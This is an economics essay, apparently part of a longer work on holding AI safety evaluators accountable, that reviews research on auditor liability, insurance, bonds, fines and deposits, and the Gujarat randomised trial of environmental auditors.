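Investors who rely on an audit get information about the company and a chance to sue the auditor if the information is bad. *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* (Dye, 1993) presents a model in which the audit fee covers both. The right to sue resembles a financial option, because it is worth nothing if the audit was adequate and may be worth a lot if it wasn't. Its value depends on how much the auditor owns.

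Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a court finds an audit substandard after investors have lost $100 million. Before the audit, the right to sue is worth $1 million if the auditor has $50 million, but only $100,000 if the auditor has $5 million. The richer auditor could therefore charge up to $900,000 more for an identical audit.

Auditors with more to lose earn higher fees, but those fees don't necessarily make a large stake pay for itself, because part of the higher fee only covers the auditor's expected payments to investors. Somebody also has to want the protection enough to pay for it. A company has a reason to hire an auditor worth suing because investors may pay more for its shares. It has no such reason when a bad report would hurt bystanders who buy nothing from it.

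Auditors can also reduce what they have to lose. Dye (1995), in *Incorporation and the Audit Market*, modelled a change in the law that lets auditors limit their liability by forming corporations. In his model, the richest auditors incorporate, take wealth out of their corporations and earn more than before, while the poorest earn less or leave the market. Presumably the poorest had an advantage under unlimited liability because they risked less on each audit, and incorporation let their richer competitors risk less too.

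Suppose a firm has 20 partners with $2 million each. If they are personally liable, they have $40 million at stake. If they incorporate and leave $3 million in the firm, they are as rich as before but have only $3 million at stake. According to Cunningham, all four of the largest audit firms became limited liability partnerships once the law allowed it in the early 1990s, which he describes as a kind of cap on damages.

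An asset requirement has the same weakness if the regulator checks a firm's accounts only once. Money in escrow can't leave this way, which is the best argument for a bond over ordinary liability. But the partners' money is then tied up for as long as a bad report might go undetected, and they will want to charge for that.

### When insurance removes the deterrent

Insurance can ensure that victims get paid even if the firm can't cover the damage, but it can also make the firm less careful. Shavell's example is an electricity company worth $200 million with a nuclear plant that could do $1 billion of damage. Without insurance, the company has $200 million to lose, so it has a good reason to train the plant's operators properly. If the law requires $1 billion of insurance, the victims of an accident will get their money, but the company may cut back on training unless the insurer notices and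 charges more. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently because of this danger.

Poor firms usually don't want full insurance. If a firm with $30,000 in assets insures against a $100,000 liability, 70% of its premium covers losses that the victims would otherwise have borne. This is why governments often make such insurance compulsory.

Compulsory insurance can increase care if the insurer can see how careful its customer is. In Shavell's later article, someone with $100,000 in assets has a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 million of harm. A precaution that cuts that chance by a tenth of a percentage point saves him $100 in expected liability. If he has to buy $500,000 of cover and the insurer can see the precaution, it saves him $500 in premium, as much as an uninsured person with $500,000 in assets would save in expected liability.

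The insured party gets no discount for a precaution the insurer can't see, so he has less reason to take it. Paying the premium weakens his incentive slightly further, because a $10,000 premium leaves him with only $90,000 to lose. In the simplest version of the model, he takes no care at all if he must buy full insurance from an insurer that can't observe his care. Shavell concludes that an asset requirement may then be better than an insurance requirement.

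Insurers can check equipment more easily than behaviour. They could confirm that an evaluator employs qualified people, keeps records and has a second person review each report, but they would struggle to tell whether the evaluator tried hard enough to find a fault, which is usually what matters.

In a related argument, Cunningham says that outside insurance leaves audit firms in charge of preventing failures while the insurer pays for them. From the late 1970s the largest firms set up their own insurance subsidiaries, so that the people who could prevent a failure also bore its cost. He thought this was probably better than outside insurance, but he couldn't be sure because the firms published almost nothing about their finances.

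A surety has the same trouble observing care, but the evaluator has to repay any claims the surety pays, so it still has a reason to be careful, up to the limit of what it and its owners possess. If the bond is far above that limit, the surety will want collateral or refuse to write it. That screening keeps out firms that are likely to fail but, like an asset requirement, also excludes honest new firms with little money.

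In principle, a more elaborate contract could do better. Feess and Nell (1998) modelled a company whose manager and auditor can both be careless unobserved. They found that combining strict liability for the auditor, an audit fee that depends on the outcome and fairly priced insurance can give both the right incentives without punitive damages. But auditors' professional rules have long restricted such contingent fees, because they can also tempt an auditor to change the results.

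### Why punishing only false approvals makes evaluators too cautious

A large stake can also lead to defensive reporting, even by an evaluator that is honest and that nobody is bribing.

Suppose an evaluator has tested a product carefully and still isn't sure whether it is dangerous. If the evaluator approves the product, the client will send it more work worth $0.4 million. If it approves a dangerous product, it loses a $10 million bond. For simplicity, assume that false approvals are always discovered.

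| The evaluator's report | Product is safe | Product is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Gains $0.4 million | Loses $9.6 million |
| Reject, with no penalty for false rejection | 0 | 0 |
| Reject, with a $2 million penalty for false rejection | Loses $2 million | 0 |

With no penalty for false rejection, the evaluator compares the first two rows. If it thinks the product is dangerous with probability r, approving is worth 0.4 − 10r million dollars to it, which is positive only if r is below 4 per cent. Without the extra work from the client, the evaluator would never gain from approving anything.

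Whether 4 per cent is too cautious depends on the product. Suppose approving a dangerous product does $80 million of harm and rejecting a safe one wastes $20 million. Approval is then the right decision when 80r is less than 20(1 − r), which means r is below 20 per cent. The evaluator will wrongly reject every product with r between 4 and 20 per cent. A bigger bond lowers the evaluator's threshold further, so it rejects more products that should be approved.

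A $2 million penalty for false rejection corrects this. The evaluator then approves if 0.4 − 10r is greater than −2(1 − r), which again gives a threshold of 20 per cent. Making the two penalties equal would be a serious mistake, because if a false rejection also cost $10 million, the evaluator would approve products that were slightly more likely than not to be dangerous. Each penalty has to match the harm from that kind of error, adjusted for whatever the client is offering.

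The penalty also has to reflect how often each kind of error is detected. A false approval may be discovered when the product hurts someone, but a safe product kept off the market produces no such evidence, so the regulator would need backchecks, meaning independent repeats of the evaluator's tests. If backchecks detected one false rejection in ten, the penalty for each one detected would have to rise from $2 million to $20 million, twice the bond for a false approval. Evaluators would then have good reason to fear being penalized because of a mistaken backcheck.

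Some evaluators may respond by testing too much instead. *Auditors' skill, auditing standards, litigation, and audit quality* (1999) models auditors of differing ability who face courts that make mistakes. If outsiders can't judge an auditor's skill, the best auditors do more than the standard requires, and if the courts err often enough, they offer to settle lawsuits even though they took proper care. Raising the standard can therefore lead good firms to audit too much. It also makes some of the least skilled auditors do worse work, presumably because they give up trying to meet it, and average quality can fall.

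### Four designs for financial gatekeepers

Lawyers call auditors and rating agencies gatekeepers because companies need their approval to raise money from investors. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s and the 2008 financial crisis, scholars proposed several ways to give gatekeepers a manageable stake.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, wanted auditors to pay for false accounts whether or not they had been careless, but only up to a cap. The cap would be perhaps ten times the auditor's highest recent annual income from the client. Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, calculates that with an average audit fee of $1.3 million the cap would be $13 million, a little less than the average securities class action settlement at the time.

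A penalty of ten times annual revenue can be enough to deter an auditor from going along with a fraud. If going along keeps the client for five more years at a profit margin of 20 per cent, the auditor gains one year's revenue. The penalty outweighs that gain if going along raises the auditor's chance of having to pay by more than 10 percentage points. But under strict liability an honest auditor also pays for any fraud it misses, so the increase might be smaller than that.

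Partnoy's main objection is that the cap doesn't depend on the damage. An auditor would owe the same multiple of its fees for a fraud that cost investors $100 as for one that cost them $100 million, so it would be too careful about small frauds and not careful enough about large ones. He also points out that auditors would find it harder to charge risky clients more, because the higher fee would raise the cap. An extra $200,000 in fees would add $2 million to what the auditor could lose.

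He preferred to make the auditor pay a percentage of whatever the client ends up owing. The law would set a minimum percentage, and auditors could promise more. Investors could then see how much of its own money an auditor was willing to risk on a set of accounts. Cunningham replies that even a small percentage of a very large judgment could bankrupt an audit firm, the outcome Coffee's cap was meant to prevent.

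Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed financial statement insurance, in which a company buys a policy that compensates investors if its accounts turn out to be wrong, and the insurer chooses and pays the auditor. Because the insurer loses money when the audit is bad, a reputation for strictness should win an auditor business instead of driving it away. An insurer that doubts the accounts can also charge a higher premium rather than refuse to cover them, which makes defensive reporting less damaging.

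The insurer still has to judge the quality of the auditor's work and be able to pay when a large company collapses. In *Choosing Gatekeepers*, Cunningham (2004) supported letting companies try the scheme if their investors agreed, but identified the relation between state insurance law and federal securities regulation as a chief challenge. The scheme also needs losses that an insurer can measure and price, so it suits a fall in a share price better than most kinds of physical or social harm.

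Cunningham later proposed that audit firms sell catastrophe bonds to cover the rare failure that could destroy a firm. These bonds are loans from investors rather than deposits, and insurers already used them for hurricanes and floods. The investors earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a stated disaster happens, in this case an enormous judgment against the auditor. Cunningham was answering the argument that auditors needed caps on damages because they couldn't get enough insurance.

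These bonds would help compensate victims and keep the firm alive, but the money at risk belongs to the investors, who could discipline the firm only by demanding more interest when they thought its audits were getting worse. To judge that, they would need to know about its controls, finances and past failures, and Cunningham himself complains that audit firms disclose virtually none of this. Cheap catastrophe cover might therefore have the same effect as the electricity company's compulsory insurance.

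The last design is for credit rating agencies, which debt issuers pay to rate their debt. Rhee (2014), in *On Duopoly*, doubts that reputation works as a bond in this industry, because a few firms dominate it and most issuers need ratings. An agency that inflated its ratings could please buyers as well as issuers, since some investors wanted inflated ratings so that they could hold riskier and more profitable debt than regulators would otherwise have allowed.

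Yair Listokin and Benjamin Taibleson proposed paying credit rating agencies in the debt they rate. Suppose an agency's fee is $500,000 and its rating implies that each bond is worth $100, so it receives 5,000 bonds instead of cash. If the rating was inflated and the bonds are worth $90, its fee is worth $450,000. Nobody has to prove fraud or carelessness, and the agency doesn't have to put up any money in advance.

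But the agency has lost only $50,000. It can never lose more than its fee, whereas the formula for a deterrent bond usually gives a large multiple of the gain. If the inflated rating brings in another $500,000 job at a decent profit, the agency will still gain overall. It could also undo the incentive by selling the bonds or betting against them, so someone would have to prevent both.

The agency also has an incentive to underrate. If it values a $100 bond at only $80, a $500,000 fee paid in bonds gets it 6,250 of them, which are really worth $625,000. Issuers would avoid an agency that did this often, but that check relies on issuers being able to choose their rater, which is what led to inflated ratings.

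## Experiments on fines, deposits and auditors' liability

Under the no-shirk condition, a small penalty should deter misconduct slightly and a large one should deter it more. But when two economists had day-care centres in Israel introduce a small penalty for parents who came late in 1998, lateness increased.

### A fine for late parents

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, most with about 35 children. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and if a parent was late, a teacher had to stay with the child. The parents' contract gave the closing time but no consequence for missing it.

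For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. They then chose six of the centres at random and introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late. A babysitter at the time earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The fines went on the monthly bill, and the owner kept the money. Twelve weeks later the centres withdrew the fine, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

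The centres' weekly figures give these averages:

| Period | Late arrivals per week, six centres with the fine | Late arrivals per week, four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, rest of the fine | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled and stayed high after the fine ended, but most parents still came on time. A centre with 34 children has 170 pick-ups a week, so roughly 5 per cent of pick-ups were late before the fine and 11 per cent by the end.

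Gneezy and Rustichini offered two main explanations. One is that the fine gave parents information. Before the fine, parents didn't know whether the manager was mild or severe. A severe manager might expel a child whose parents were often late, so parents avoided being late too often. When the manager announced a fine of 10 shekels, they concluded this was the worst she would do. Many of them valued the extra time at more than 10 shekels, so they took it. Withdrawing the fine made no difference because they still knew she was mild. This explanation works even if every parent is perfectly selfish.

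The other explanation is that the fine turned a favour into a purchase. Parents had felt they shouldn't take advantage of a kind teacher, but once her time had a price, they felt free to buy as much as they liked. This effect, called crowding out, doesn't easily explain why parents kept coming late after the fine ended and the teacher was again staying for nothing. To explain that, Gneezy and Rustichini had to add another rule, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", and they admitted that needing a separate norm for each fact was inelegant.

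Gneezy and Rustichini had some support from another experiment, in which they paid people 60 shekels to take part and then gave them 50 questions from an IQ test. People promised an extra tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than people promised nothing extra. The tiny payment seems to have made them think of the test as a badly paid job. But Gneezy and Rustichini said they couldn't tell from their day-care data which explanation was right.

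The two explanations have different implications for bonds. If the fine changed behavior by giving information, an evaluator that used to worry vaguely about lawsuits and bans might conclude from a published bond that forfeiture is the worst that can happen. A regulator could prevent this by keeping both in place and reminding evaluators of them. If the fine changed behavior by crowding out conscience, the bond has to be large enough to make up for the sense of duty it weakens.

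Suppose an evaluator would refuse any bribe below $1 million out of conscience alone. A regulator then introduces a $5 million bond, and a false pass raises the evaluator's chance of forfeiting it by 8 percentage points, an expected loss of $400,000. If the evaluator now thinks of forfeiture as a fee and its conscience no longer matters, it will accept any bribe above $400,000, so the bond has reduced the bribe needed to corrupt the evaluator.

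More generally, let m be the smallest bribe that would have overcome the evaluator's conscience, and let c be the share of m that the bond displaces. With p and q as the chances of forfeiture for dishonest and honest work, the bond improves on having no bond only if

bond > c × m / (p − q)

In the example, the bond has to exceed $12.5 million if it displaces all of the evaluator's conscience and $6.25 million if it displaces half. Crowding out is therefore a much stronger objection to small bonds than to large ones. It also makes temporary bonds risky, because if the evaluator's conscience doesn't recover, nothing restrains the evaluator once the bond ends.

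### How far to trust the day-care result

Late arrivals rose by more than five a week in every centre with the fine and by less than one in every centre without it. If the fine had no effect, the chance that the six fined centres would have the six largest increases would be about 1 in 210. The short baseline of four weeks and the large differences between centres are therefore not very serious problems. Before the fine, one centre averaged fewer than five late arrivals a week and two averaged more than 13.

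More worryingly, the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein complained in remarks quoted by Econlib that nobody had tried to control the accuracy of the research assistants' records, and that he wasn't allowed to talk to the teachers.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, reported a follow-up experiment that partly answers Rubinstein. It again had ten centres, four of them without a fine, but this time the researchers recorded each family's lateness over 18 weeks. The managers agreed that Rubinstein could phone them, and some parents confirmed in interviews that the centres collected the 10 shekels. Lateness again rose under the fine, and it rose further when the fine ended.

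The families who had been late most often at the start increased their lateness the most. This would be expected if they were buying time, since they presumably valued it most. But they may also have had the most reason to fear a severe manager, so the pattern doesn't show which explanation is right. The follow-up exists only as a short unpublished draft by the same two economists, so it isn't an independent replication. Even so, it makes careless record-keeping a less likely explanation for the first result.

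Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a fine still a price?*, tested the claim with surveys. They asked people recruited through Amazon's MTurk, a website for small paid tasks, to imagine being parents at a day-care centre, and randomly assigned them to one of two fines or to a measure that appealed to social norms. People expected to be late less often if there was a fine, and went back to their original answers when it ended. A second survey, about reporting income for tax, had similar results. They also asked people for their reasons and found little sign that fines made them less concerned about whether lateness was wrong.

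The surveys make it harder to believe that crowding out is the usual response to a fine. They can't show that Gneezy and Rustichini miscounted, because people aren't always good at predicting what they would do, and it's easy to say you would be on time in a hypothetical situation.

The original fine was also small and flat, so once a parent was more than ten minutes late, another half-hour cost nothing extra. Gneezy and Rustichini accepted that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. They had the impression that parents were seldom late at American centres that charged more for longer delays, but they hadn't measured this.

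In 2013, the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine tried something closer to the American system in its 32 after-school centres. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) describes a penalty of €1 to €10 for each quarter of an hour that parents were late, depending on the family's income. A couple who both earned the minimum wage would pay €12 for an hour, more than either of them earned in that time. The town also reserved the right to exclude children whose parents were repeatedly late, without saying exactly when it would do so, but it did not use this power in the first year.

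Late arrivals fell by about 40 per cent, from an estimated 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013. The 2012 figure is extrapolated from the 11 centres with usable records, and there was no control group. But managers recorded lateness less thoroughly before the penalty than after it, so the real drop may have been larger.

Deschamps and Pénin think the threat of exclusion helped because parents still couldn't be sure what repeated lateness would lead to. They also credit the way the town introduced the penalty. Parents had helped design it over a year of meetings, and the town wrote to them about the staff's evenings rather than the cost of overtime. All of this changed at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the money. Lateness was also far rarer than in Haifa to begin with, at about 0.6 per cent of pick-ups.

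Legal liability can strengthen people's concern for others. Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019), in *Laws and Norms*, ran a laboratory experiment in which participants could benefit themselves by taking actions that might cost strangers money. Some had no legal duty to pay for the harm, some were strictly liable for it, and others were liable only if the action did more harm than good overall (a negligence rule). In some versions, enforcement was too weak to deter a selfish participant. Liability made participants behave more considerately, and strict liability seemed to do so more than negligence. Perhaps participants took the rule as a sign of what they owed each other. Evaluators might see a bond the same way, particularly if their rivals had to post one too.

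### Deposits that smokers could lose

Unlike a fine, a bond must be posted in advance, and people may refuse. The best evidence on refusal comes from smokers trying to quit.

In *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, Halpern, French and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 2,538 people to usual care or one of four programmes. The participants were employees of the American pharmacy company CVS Caremark or their friends and relatives. Two programmes paid a reward of about $800 for quitting. The other two asked smokers to deposit $150 of their own money, which they got back with another $650 if they quit and lost if they didn't. One programme of each kind was for individuals and the other was for groups of six, which made little difference.

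Ninety per cent of smokers offered a reward programme for quitting accepted it, but only 13.7 per cent of those offered a deposit programme did. Six months later, 15.7 per cent of everyone offered a reward had stayed off cigarettes, compared with 10.2 per cent of everyone offered a deposit and 6 per cent of those in usual care. At 12 months, only the reward programmes were still significantly better than usual care, according to *Financial incentive programs significantly improve smoking cessation* (Cheung and Gao, 2015).

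Halpern and colleagues estimated that, among people who would accept either programme, the deposit raised the quitting rate by 13.2 percentage points more than the reward did. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 3 to 23 points. The researchers used the random assignment to make it because someone who will bet $150 on quitting is probably more determined than most, which could bias a direct comparison of the people who accepted each programme.

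A regulator that studied only bonded evaluators might find that they do excellent work and conclude that bonds improve evaluation, when the bond had mostly driven away everyone else. Halpern and colleagues avoided this mistake. Whether driving evaluators away is bad depends on which ones leave. It is good to lose an evaluator that refuses a bond because it plans to sell false passes. But a careful evaluator might also refuse because it fears wrongful forfeiture or doesn't have the money, while a careless one that thinks it never makes mistakes signs up.

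People who accept a stake may also differ in how they respond to it. Halpern, French and colleagues later found in *Reward- and Deposit-Based Financial Incentives for Smoking Cessation* that deposits worked better than usual care specifically among men, people with higher incomes and people who often failed to pay their bills.

Anderson, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Combined Financial Incentives and Deposit Contract Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, looked for a way to make deposits more acceptable. Their participants were 311 smokers in Connecticut on Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and more than half had household incomes below about $10,000. Smokers could earn up to $300 in the first two months for quitting and using support services. At the start, the researchers asked 59 of them whether they would put their future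 earnings into a deposit, which they would lose if they went back to smoking, and 26 agreed. Others got the same choice only after they had quit and earned the money. Six people reached that point, and none made a deposit.

Six people is a tiny sample, and it's easy to pledge money that one may never earn. Most of those who agreed at the start never quit, so their deposits stayed empty, and the trial was too small to show whether the deposits helped anyone. But 44 per cent agreed, compared with 13.7 per cent in the CVS trial and 11 per cent in an earlier trial that Anderson and colleagues cite. Evaluators might similarly be more willing to have part of each future fee held back than to put up cash. That would also suit new firms with little money, though they would have almost nothing at stake in their first few reports.

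### Auditors in laboratory markets

Accounting researchers have built small audit markets in the laboratory, where participants play auditors and their customers. In one of these games, described in *Uncertain Litigation Cost and Seller Behavior*, auditors submit sealed offers each period to carry out an investigation, and an auditor who gets the job then chooses low or high effort. The auditor knows what the effort will cost but not what litigation will cost. The experiment addresses a concern that auditors will focus on the cost of effort because it is easier to think about.

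Suppose, for example, that high effort costs an auditor $10 and leaves a 5 per cent chance of a $50 lawsuit, for an expected total of $12.50. Low effort costs $4 but leaves a 20 per cent chance of the same lawsuit, for an expected total of $14. An auditor who accounts for the lawsuit risk will choose high effort and bid at least $12.50. An auditor who forgets it will choose low effort and bid $5. If the customer takes the lowest bid, the second auditor wins the job and loses $9 on average.

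When auditors compete on price, the work can go to whichever one takes the penalty least seriously. The same could happen with a bond, because an evaluator that underestimates its chance of forfeiture can underbid one that estimates it realistically. A surety would help a little by charging a premium in advance, which turns part of the uncertain cost into a known one, but sureties can't easily tell which evaluators are careless.

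Other experiments have varied the liability rule. *Negligence Versus Strict Liability Regimes in Auditing* (Dopuch and King, 1990) compared negligence with strict liability. *An Experimental Investigation of Alternative Damage-Sharing Liability Regimes with an Auditing Perspective* (Dopuch, King and Schatzberg, 1994) compared rules for sharing damages. These rules matter most when the company that misreported is bankrupt, because the auditor may then have to pay the company's share as well as its own.

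King and Schwartz (2000), in *An Experimental Investigation of Auditors' Liability*, combined the two liability rules with two ways of calculating damages. Under one, the auditor refunds the investor's actual loss, and under the other, the damages don't depend on the amount invested.

Refunding investors' losses can encourage reckless investment. Suppose an investor can put an extra $100 into a company that has a one-in-five chance of failing. The extra $100 becomes $115 if the company succeeds and is lost if it fails, so it returns $92 on average and isn't worth investing. But if a strictly liable auditor has to refund the loss, the average return rises to $112 and the investor goes ahead. If damages don't depend on the amount invested, the extra $100 is again not worth investing. A bond that repays users in proportion to their losses could similarly lead them to rely too heavily on a safety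 report. A fixed forfeiture paid into a public fund wouldn't have that effect.

The participants' choices deviated from the theoretical predictions, and King and Schwartz explored why. A regulator should therefore be wary of setting a bond at exactly the size a formula gives, even if it knew all the probabilities.

### From parents and patients to firms

Laboratory markets simplify the hardest part of a negligence rule, which is deciding what careful work would have involved. When an auditor can choose only low or high effort, the experimenter can see which one it chose. A tribunal judging an AI evaluator would spend most of its time on that question. The stakes in the laboratory are also small, because universities would not allow an experiment that could ruin a student financially.

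The day-care parents also had little at stake, and they were certain to be caught. A false safety report might be discovered one time in ten, perhaps years later. How people respond to a sure loss of $2.70 is a poor guide to how a firm would respond to a 10 per cent chance of losing $30 million. No one was paying the parents to be late, whereas a developer can offer an evaluator more money for a false report when the penalty goes up.

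Firms might be less prone to crowding out than parents, because a company with lawyers and accountants already treats legal risk as a cost. But the people who run the tests may care a lot about getting the answer right. If a large bond leads managers to have lawyers word the reports instead of the testers, the testers could lose influence even if their motives stay the same. None of these experiments could have detected that, because the parents, smokers and laboratory auditors all made their own decisions.

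Smokers who put down a deposit also wanted it to keep them from giving in to temptation later. An evaluator that intends to sell false passes will look for ways to avoid forfeiting its bond, such as hiding the evidence or moving its assets. The large benefit among willing depositors is therefore weak evidence that a bond would restrain an unwilling firm.

The smokers' reluctance to deposit money is more relevant, though firms would probably refuse less often. Smokers could turn down the deposit without losing anything, but an evaluator that refuses a compulsory bond has to close or find other work. A surety's premium is also much easier to pay than a full cash deposit.

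Gneezy, Meier and Rey-Biel (2011), in *When and Why Incentives (Don't) Work to Modify Behavior*, warn that an incentive can work at first but weaken people's other motives over time. The day-care studies lasted about five months, whereas a bond might be in force for decades. Researchers can't randomly expose large audit firms to ruinous penalties for that long, so most of the evidence on large stakes must come from changes in the law, the history of regulated trades, and occasional field trials of working auditors, such as the one in Gujarat, India.

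## The Gujarat experiment with environmental auditors

In 1995, farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court then ordered heavily polluting plants to submit yearly reports from private auditors, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie funds evaluations of development policies, including the trial described here.) The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

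*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial in which the researchers and Gujarat's pollution regulator changed auditors' incentives. In the second year, part of the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The auditors were firms with real clients, and the researchers could compare their readings with independent measurements.

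### Reports for less than the cost of measuring

The rules required an auditor to spend about a day at each plant in each of three seasons, sampling its waste water and chimney gases. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. If it disliked a report, it could hire someone more lenient the next year.

As safeguards, the scheme limited each team to 15 plants a year and each firm to three consecutive years at the same plant. The regulator could also decertify an auditor that filed an inaccurate report and void its reports for other plants. An auditor's licence was therefore a forfeitable stake, and a false report for one plant put the income from all the others at risk, much as DeAngelo argued for accounting firms.

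This threat had little effect because hardly anyone checked the readings. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that an honest audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples.

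The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Manufacturers then went to court to abolish the scheme, partly because the regulator never did anything with the reports. They lost in 2010, and the court told the regulator to make sure the data did not "collect dust in the archives" (quoted in Harvard Kennedy School, 2016).

### Four changes at once

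The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system, and the others continued as before.

Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor it had to use. Auditors got a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings without warning, at the same places and typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew about these backchecks but not when they would happen.

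In the first year, the researchers announced no penalty for inaccurate readings. In the second, they scored each auditor against the backchecks and set its fee accordingly. For each pollutant, they subtracted the backcheck reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings, which puts different pollutants on the same scale. They then calculated

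score = ½ × (average difference for water + average difference for air)

An auditor whose readings matched the backchecks exactly would score zero, and one whose readings were half a standard deviation too low would score −0.5. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000. The average fee was still 45,000.

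### How the accuracy pay differed from a bond

The difference between the highest and lowest fees was 17,500 rupees, a third of the highest fee. An auditor could lose this amount but didn't have to deposit anything, so a new firm with no savings could take part. In both years, more auditors applied than the trial could use, whereas most smokers refused to put down a deposit.

An auditor would normally lose a bond only after someone found that it had broken a rule. In Gujarat, the researchers ranked the auditors, so a quarter of them got the lowest fee even if everyone was honest. That would be intolerable with a large bond, but here a careful auditor could lose at most about $350 per plant, and nobody needed a hearing to decide whether an inaccurate reading was a lie or a mistake.

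The formula also reduced the risk of punishing honest auditors. Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest reading could easily differ from a backcheck ten days later. Averaging would cancel many of these differences, because some would be positive and others negative. An auditor that always reported too little pollution would still have a negative score. Exaggerating pollution would also move an auditor's score away from zero, so the formula didn't encourage auditors to overreport as a precaution.

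Honest auditors could still be penalized unfairly in one way. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters properly that day. An unannounced backcheck would then find more pollution than the auditor had reported, making the auditor look lenient.

The researchers could detect a dishonest auditor without checking most of its work. If an auditor visits ten plants three times a year and each visit has a one-in-five chance of a backcheck, its chance of avoiding every backcheck that year is about 1 in 800. Since its score set its fee for every plant, a few backchecks could reduce its income from all of them.

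Even so, the accuracy pay was too small to keep a purely selfish auditor honest. Duflo and colleagues estimated that travel, sampling and laboratory work cost about 26,000 rupees per plant. An auditor that made up its readings would save that amount and lose at most 17,500 rupees in fees, so it would gain about 8,500 rupees even if its score was certain to put it in the lowest group.

Auditors must therefore have had other reasons to be accurate. Backchecks may have made them take the old threat of decertification seriously, although the regulator received only an aggregated summary of the auditors' accuracy after the first year. Some auditors may have preferred to do honest work once the fee covered it and the plant couldn't fire them for it.

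### What the backchecks found

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. They could then compare the two groups directly.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit (75–100 per cent of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
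| Readings, for all pollutants, that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Average amount by which auditors understated pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, while the backchecks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Auditors seem to have made up numbers that were low enough to pass but not so low that they attracted attention. They reported numbers just under the limit even for some very clean plants, presumably because making up a number was cheaper than taking a sample.

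Some of the apparently false readings could have been accurate if plants cleaned up for the auditor's visit. That doesn't easily explain why so many readings fell just below the limit, or why auditors charged less than the measurements would have cost to take.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but auditors still reported far more readings just under the particle limit than the backchecks found.

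Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the reduction in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The result also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had evidence that the extreme readings were real.

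The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The regulator's penalties probably explain why. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of its actions against plants less than 50 per cent over it. An honest report was therefore much more dangerous for a very dirty plant than for one slightly over the limit.

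Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive, partly because they counted only the equipment cost of reducing pollution.

### The same auditors under both systems

The new system might have attracted better auditors without making anyone more honest, much as the deposit programmes probably attracted the more determined smokers.

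Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a pollutant was within the limit when they audited a plant in the new system than when they audited one in the old system. The difference across all firms was smaller, at 15 points, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the result.

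Audit firms that reported honestly at some plants kept giving favourable reports at others, where the plant still chose them and nobody had announced backchecks. Extra income alone cannot explain this difference, because a firm could have spent the higher fees on better work at all of its plants.

This comparison is less certain when it uses the gap between audit and backcheck readings, which accounts for real differences in pollution between plants. The estimate is then 0.15 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.12. If the new system had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 12 per cent of the time.

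There is also tentative evidence that backchecks worked partly because auditors feared further backchecks. When the researchers began backchecking plants under the old system, auditors that had recently been backchecked started reporting more accurately at other plants under that system. They had probably realised that those plants could now be backchecked too.

### How much the accuracy pay added

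The trial can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, backchecks and accuracy pay, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The researchers say they had too few plants to test each change on its own. But accuracy pay started a year later than the others, so its effect might appear as a jump at the start of the second year.

When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants in the old system, after allowing for trends in both groups (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.08 to 0.44). The estimate was similar when Duflo and colleagues allowed the trends to curve.

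This is reasonable evidence that the pay mattered, but much weaker than the evidence for the whole package. The researchers had no backchecks under the old system in the first year, so they measured how much pollution auditors reported rather than how accurate the reports were. Auditors mostly underreported pollution, so higher readings were probably more accurate.

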